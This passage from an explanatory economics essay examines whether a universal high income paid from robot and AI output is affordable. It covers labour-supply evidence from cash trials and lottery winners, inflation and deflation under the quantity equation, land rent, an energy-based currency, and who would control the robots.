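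A universal high income would also add to the money the government has to raise each year. The 11 percent transfer alone would cost about three times as much as the interest on the debt. If the government borrowed the money, the debt would grow by 11 percent of output every year before interest. In Wossnig's simulations, a government that paid a universal income out of a 15 percent income tax fell into debt that grew without limit, while one with a 30 percent income tax stayed solvent. Paying with newly created money would avoid the borrowing, but only if it didn't cause inflation.

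### What people do with money they have not earned

Until robots can do all the necessary work, a universal income also has to leave enough people willing to do the rest. If many people stop working because of the payment, the economy that funds it shrinks.

In the largest American trial of cash payments, OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes a basic income of $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by two to four percentage points, according to Wossnig's summary, and recipients spent much of the time they gained on leisure. A four-point fall across the working-age population would remove about one worker in 20 and might reduce output by 3 percent, which a country could afford. Growiec and colleagues report that trials elsewhere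 generally found small effects on work and improvements in well-being, though no country has adopted a permanent universal income.

Trials like these provide little evidence about a high income. The recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, so leaving a good job would have been risky. The payment was too small for most people to live on, and nobody had to pay higher taxes for it.

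Lottery winners are a closer comparison, because some win enough to live on for life and chance decides who wins. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1.1 percent of the prize. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) found a much larger response among American winners, whose earnings fell by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income.

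The two estimates imply very different effects on work if applied to an income of $100,000. At a 5 percent return, a $2 million prize produces $100,000 a year. By the Swedish estimate, the winner would earn about $22,000 a year less, so many people would work shorter hours but most would keep a job. By the American estimate, earnings would fall by about $50,000, which is close to everything a typical American worker earns. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond most of the prizes in the data. Lottery winners can also hire people who still work, but if everyone received $100,000 at once, there might be fewer people to hire.

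In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century and that people would work about 15 hours a week. He was right about living standards, as output per American is now about seven times what it was in 1930. But American employees still work about 34 hours a week on average.

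The lottery studies suggest that a high universal income would reduce work much more than rising wages have. The gains since 1930 reached most people as higher wages, which also raise the pay people give up for each hour off. Someone who earns $40 an hour gives up more by going home early than someone who earns $6. A universal income arrives whether or not anyone works, so it makes people richer without raising the pay they lose by taking time off. Lottery winnings work the same way, so the lottery studies are a better guide than the past century to how people with a universal income would choose between more goods and more free time.

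How much it matters if people stop working depends on when the payments start. If robots can already do the work that limits production, people who retire at 30 will reduce output very little. If the country still needs electricians to build power stations and nurses to turn patients at night, a payment of $100,000 would lead many of them to quit. Employers would have to raise pay a great deal to keep them, which would raise the prices of what they produce.

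## Whether robot output would prevent inflation or make money irrelevant

Musk expects prices to stay level or fall under a universal income, even if it leads many people to quit work. When he proposed federal cheques, he wrote that AI and robots would increase output far more than the government would increase the money supply, "so there will not be inflation." He has also said that money would not matter at all by 2036. The inflation claim is about the growth rates of output and the money supply, and is fairly easy to test. Whether money would stop mattering depends on what would still be scarce in a world full of robots.

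### What $1,000 a month in new money would do to prices

Economists compare money with output by using the quantity equation:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar buys newly produced goods and services), P is the price level and Y is real output. The equation is true by definition, because V is calculated as total spending divided by money. Using it to predict prices requires knowing something about V. If V stays the same, prices rise when money grows faster than output and fall when it grows more slowly.

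The usual American measure of money, M2, covers cash, most bank deposits and small investors' money-market funds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*, M2 was $23.5 trillion in October 2026, 5.9 percent more than a year earlier. V was 1.41 in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* (2026), so each dollar of M2 paid for about $1.41 of output a year.

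If the government created money to pay $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million adults, it would add $3.24 trillion a year, raising M2 by 13.8 percent in the first year. If velocity stayed the same and banks created no other new money, output would have to grow by the same percentage to keep prices level. If M2 kept growing at last year's rate on top of these payments, output would have to grow by almost 20 percent.

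| Growth of output per year | Change in prices in the first year | Change in prices after ten years | What $1,000 would then buy, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +11.5% | +95% | $510 |
| 4.3% | +9.1% | +56% | $640 |
| 10% | +3.4% | −8% | $1,090 |
| 26% | −9.7% | −76% | $4,240 |

Musk is right that the cheques would not cause inflation if the economy grew by 26 percent a year, as he predicts. After ten years of that growth, $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, would buy what about $51,000 a year buys now. If the economy grew by 4.3 percent a year, the latest quarter's annual rate, prices would rise by more than half in ten years and the cheque would lose a third of its value.

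The table favours Musk's argument because the cheque in it never increases. If the payment instead stays at a fixed share of output, the money supply must grow each year by that share times the velocity of money. The basic income of 11 percent of output would then increase the money supply by about 15.5 percent a year, and a payment of a third of output would increase it by 47 percent. Even if output grew 26 percent a year, the government could pay out no more than about 18 percent of output in new money without raising prices. At 4.3 percent growth, the limit is 3 percent of output, or about $2,900 a year for each resident.

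The present economy is far from these conditions. In the second quarter of 2026, total spending on American output grew at an annual rate of 8.0 percent, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Real output grew at a rate of only 1.5 percent, later revised to 2.2 percent, so most of the extra spending went to higher prices. Food and energy contributed, but consumer prices rose at a rate of 3.6 percent even without them.

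### Cheques paid for with taxes

A cheque funded by taxes creates no new money, because the government takes as many dollars out of some bank accounts as it puts into others. It can still raise prices a little by raising velocity. If a tax moves $1 trillion a year from people who would have spent half of it to people who spend 90 percent, spending rises by $400 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of output. If output doesn't respond, prices rise once by about 1 percent, whereas cheques paid in new money raise prices every year.

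Widerquist has this extra spending in mind when he calls Musk's forecast possible but wishful. He thinks nobody can rely on fast growth to pay for a basic income year after year, so the government will probably have to discourage spending by wealthier people at some point, and taxes are the best tool for that. His position is safer because the government can cut the tax if robots turn out to be as productive as Musk expects. Without a tax in place, a government would have to choose between inflation and stopping payments that people live on if robots produced less than expected.

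Musk's argument also leaves out velocity, which can change a lot. In the first year of the Covid pandemic, M2 grew by about a quarter, but people held on to much of the money, so velocity fell by about a fifth and prices hardly moved at first. Prices then rose quickly, and by mid-2022 American consumer prices were about 9 percent higher than a year earlier. Broken supply chains and expensive energy also contributed, so the pandemic does not show how much inflation the cheques alone caused. It does show that inflation can stay low for a year or more after a large increase in the money supply.

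Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance minister, rejected Musk's forecast. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes him as saying that robots will not produce more than money or demand can absorb, and that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it. He gave no figures, but his doubt about output is well founded for the near future, since output would have to grow several times faster than it does now. A government that creates its own currency can always make the payments, though everyone's money would then buy less. Sanyal's bankruptcy warning fits better if the government borrows.

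### What central bankers expect

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the US Federal Reserve in May 2026, is unusually sympathetic to the idea that AI will hold prices down. Before his appointment, he argued that AI could be a powerful force against inflation (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). On this view, higher productivity lets the economy produce more without straining its capacity, so the central bank can keep interest rates lower.

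In office he has been more careful. In his August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) called AI potentially a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital, but said it was still an open question whether it will cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, when, and who will receive the gains. He thinks money growth affects prices, so his reasoning is closer to Musk's than that of many economists. But he also said that prices do not stay stable by themselves. Consumer prices had risen by 3.7 percent over the previous 12 months, against the Federal Reserve's target of 2 percent.

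So far AI seems to be raising prices. Fed Chairman Warsh estimated that the AI buildout accounted for more than half of this year's growth in business investment. Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reports that many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for faster inflation, and in November many of them signalled support for further interest rate increases. Gulf Times' *US economy roars ahead in Q3; inflation remains high in October* (2026) reported that inflation had risen again. Levin's *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026) describes Warsh's view as a long-run bet while AI adds to inflation now.

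Data centres use steel, electricity and electricians years before they add much to output, and robot factories would do the same. Doubling the number of robots every year would require a great deal of building before the robots produced anything for people to buy. If the government began sending universal income cheques at the same time, because the first workers had lost their jobs, it would add to spending just when supply was tightest. In October, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said that AI would eventually create wealth but that the path might be "very bumpy" (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026).

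### Falling prices and debts

According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk thinks governments can simply "issue people cheques" because machines will produce so much that deflation, a general fall in prices, will be a bigger problem than inflation. Khosla also expects deflation.

If output grew tenfold in ten years while money and velocity stayed the same, prices would fall by 90 percent, or about 21 percent a year. This would increase the real burden of household debt as well as government debt. Suppose a cleaner earns $8,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it on her mortgage, leaving $6,000. Competition from robots halves her income to $4,000, and the price of everything she buys also halves. She now has $2,000 left after the mortgage, which buys what $4,000 used to buy. Her standard of living has fallen by a third, even though prices fell as fast as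 her pay.

The damage therefore depends on whether borrowers' incomes fall in dollars. Between 1929 and 1933, American prices fell by about a quarter and total income fell by nearly half, and many farmers and homeowners lost their property. Prices also fell from the 1870s to the 1890s, but output and total income grew. Even then, indebted farmers campaigned for the government to issue more money. In a robot economy, average income might stay steady while people with mortgages lost their wages.

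Deflation also makes it harder for a central bank to encourage spending. It normally does so by cutting interest rates, but rates cannot go far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. If prices fall by 21 percent a year, cash gains 26 percent in buying power. Someone who could build a robot with a 20 percent return would do better to keep the cash. Severe deflation could therefore stop investment in the robots that were supposed to cause it.

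Central banks can prevent deflation by creating money. *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Musk expects deflation partly because he thinks the money supply won't grow when robots do the work. But the money supply doesn't depend on how many people work. Banks create money when they lend, and the Federal Reserve creates it when it buys bonds. To meet its 2 percent inflation target in an economy growing by 26 percent a year, the Federal Reserve would have to keep the money supply growing by about 28 or 29 percent a year. Ten years of steep deflation would mean it had missed its target every year.

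One way to add that money is to send it to people as cheques, which economists have discussed as a cure for deflation since Milton Friedman imagined dropping banknotes from a helicopter in 1969. This is the best version of Musk's argument, but it means that people cannot have both the cheques and the falling prices in full. If new money offsets the deflation, people receive the extra goods through the cheques, and their other dollars buy no more than before.

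### What money would still be for

Musk's stronger prediction is that nobody will need money. Lichtenberg reports that he described wages as "a database for labor allocation" and said that people want money only to get goods and services. By this reasoning, money would have no use if robots supplied more goods and services than anyone could use and no one had to work.

Money has three functions. It provides a common unit for prices, so people can compare the prices of a bicycle and a haircut. It is a means of payment, which lets a baker buy shoes from a cobbler who doesn't want bread. It is also a store of value, which lets people earn now and spend later. Besides allocating labour, prices determine who gets a plot of land, a tonne of copper or an hour of a robot's time, all of which would remain scarce to some degree.

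Energy would be scarce too, because that many robots would need far more electricity than the world now generates. The trips to the Moon or Mars that Musk promises would also take enormous amounts of fuel, and if they were free for billions of people, someone would have to decide who went first.

Some things stay scarce however much energy there is. Economists call them positional goods, because people value them partly for their rank or rarity. Only one house can have the best view in town, and only a tenth of students can be in the top tenth of their class. Human attention is also limited. Even with robots, a popular singer has only 24 hours in a day and cannot have dinner with all of her fans.

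People tend to use money even when they get their necessities free. R. A. Radford, a British economist held in a German camp during the Second World War, described how prisoners received similar parcels of food and cigarettes but immediately began to trade because they wanted different things. Non-smokers swapped cigarettes for chocolate, and cigarettes became the camp's currency. Prices rose when a new batch of cigarettes arrived and fell as the men smoked them, much as the quantity equation predicts.

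Robots could still make money much less important in daily life. People in rich countries hardly think about the price of a glass of tap water, and the same might become true of food, clothes and cleaning. That would greatly help anyone who now struggles to pay for them, but it would not end the use of money.

### Free goods and scarce land

Suppose a household with $5,000 a month spends $3,500 on goods that robots could make and $1,500 on renting the land under its home. Robots then make 100 times as many of those goods, while the amount of land and the number of dollars stay the same.

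The effect on rent depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how willing people are to accept more goods in place of land. At an elasticity of one, they keep spending the same shares of their money on goods and land. At 0.5, the value used earlier for weak links, they soon have all the goods they want and use the money they save to bid for land.

| | Before robots | After, elasticity 1 | After, elasticity 0.5 |
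|---|---|---|---|
| Baskets of goods per household | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Price of one basket | $3,500 | $35 | $1.14 |
| Monthly spending on goods | $3,500 | $3,500 | $114 |
| Monthly rent for the land | $1,500 | $1,500 | $4,886 |

In the last column, goods are almost free, but money matters more than ever for housing. A household with only $2,500 a month can buy 100 baskets, but the money left covers less than half the rent. The concerts in Baumol's example became expensive for the same reason.

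If the government doubled every household's income with new money, rents would double to about $9,770 and no one would have any more land. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, made this objection to Musk's cheques, saying that everyone would compete for the same houses, land and schools. If a few people owned the land, they would receive almost all of the payment. A tax on land, which would raise little today, could then pay for much of a universal income.

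The example may exaggerate the problem, because it assumes the amount of land is fixed. Robots could build taller buildings, lay railways to distant towns and make deserts pleasant to live in. If that gave every household ten times as much usable space, the amount of space it had before would cost about $405 a month, down from $1,500. Governments would have to allow the construction, and in many cities planning rules limit it more than a shortage of builders does.

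Musk was right to leave location out of his promise that robots would build anyone a castle. People who don't mind where they live might need very little money, but anyone who wants to live near their mother, or on a particular beach, would still have to outbid other people, unless a lottery, a waiting list or an official decided who lived there. Those methods work without money, but people who were given a plot they didn't much want would try to sell it.

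### A currency of energy and mass

Musk has suggested that energy and mass could replace dollars as the measure of value. The idea has some merit in an economy where robots do all the work. The cost of a chair would be mainly the energy and materials that went into it, and a price in kilowatt-hours would partly reflect that cost. A government also could not devalue the currency to pay its bills, because it could not print energy.

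If a chair costs 40 kilowatt-hours and people can pay with a right to receive 40 kilowatt-hours, those rights are money, just as banknotes were when people could exchange them for gold. The unit would change, but there would still be prices, payments and savings.

Mass is a poor unit of currency because a kilogram of copper is worth far more than a kilogram of sand. A currency based on both mass and energy would also need an exchange rate between them, which is another price. Neither can measure the value of land. A beach takes no energy to make, so the price of a plot there in kilowatt-hours would depend on what people bid for it, as it does in dollars.

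Energy is also hard to save. Electricity has to be used almost at once or stored in batteries, which lose some of it and wear out. Most people would therefore hold a promise of future energy from a power company or a government, and would have to trust the issuer. Owners of power stations would be in the same position as gold mine owners under the gold standard.

An energy currency would also undermine Musk's federal cheques. His argument against inflation assumes that the government can create money to match the robots' output. With an energy currency, the government could only pay out energy that it owned, taxed or borrowed. If the currency supply grew by 4 percent a year, the fastest growth Musk expects in electricity outside China, while output grew by 26 percent, prices would fall by about 17 percent a year. Borrowers would then face the same problem as the cleaner with the mortgage.

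### Who decides what the robots make

The economists Riccardo Bellofiore and Giovanna Vertova (2026) criticize Musk's prediction in *The billionaire who did away with money*, a satirical essay for the Marxist journal *Historical Materialism*. They say that he confuses the ability to produce something with the right to have it. They point out that the world already grows enough food for everybody, but people still starve because access depends on money, property, war and the state. More output would not by itself change who controls it.

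Bellofiore and Vertova also argue that money matters because "it commands." When The Economist's editor asked Musk about his fortune, he played down its importance and said it gives him control over the direction of his companies for a while. Bellofiore and Vertova compare this to a king who says the crown gives him almost nothing except the ability to reign. Musk holds more than 80 percent of the voting shares in SpaceX, which he says protects its plan for a colony on Mars even if this lowers short-term profits. A tiny fraction of his wealth would buy all the food and houses he wanted, and the rest lets him decide what thousands of engineers work on.

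This is the strongest part of the essay, and it does not depend on Marxism. An economy growing by 26 percent a year might have to reinvest most of its output, so the main economic decision would be which machines to build next. A billion robots could build hospitals or rockets, and if their owners decide which, ownership matters even when everyone has enough to eat. Musk answers that AI will eventually control almost everything, so human control is temporary. That doesn't settle who controls the robots until then, and Bellofiore and Vertova complain that he changes the subject whenever anyone asks.

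The point about food is a weaker objection to abundance. Hunger persists despite plentiful harvests, but cheaper food has helped much of the world's population eat better.

Bellofiore and Vertova also note that Musk takes his picture of the future from the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines run a society without money. Banks was a socialist, and nobody in the Culture owns the machines that provide for everyone. They say Musk keeps the machines and the abundance but leaves out the common ownership. They want people to decide together what the robots are for, though they don't explain how a society would choose between millions of competing uses. Common ownership alone would not make money unnecessary. The Soviet Union abolished most private ownership of industry but still paid workers in roubles, because planners had to limit what each household could take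 from the shops.
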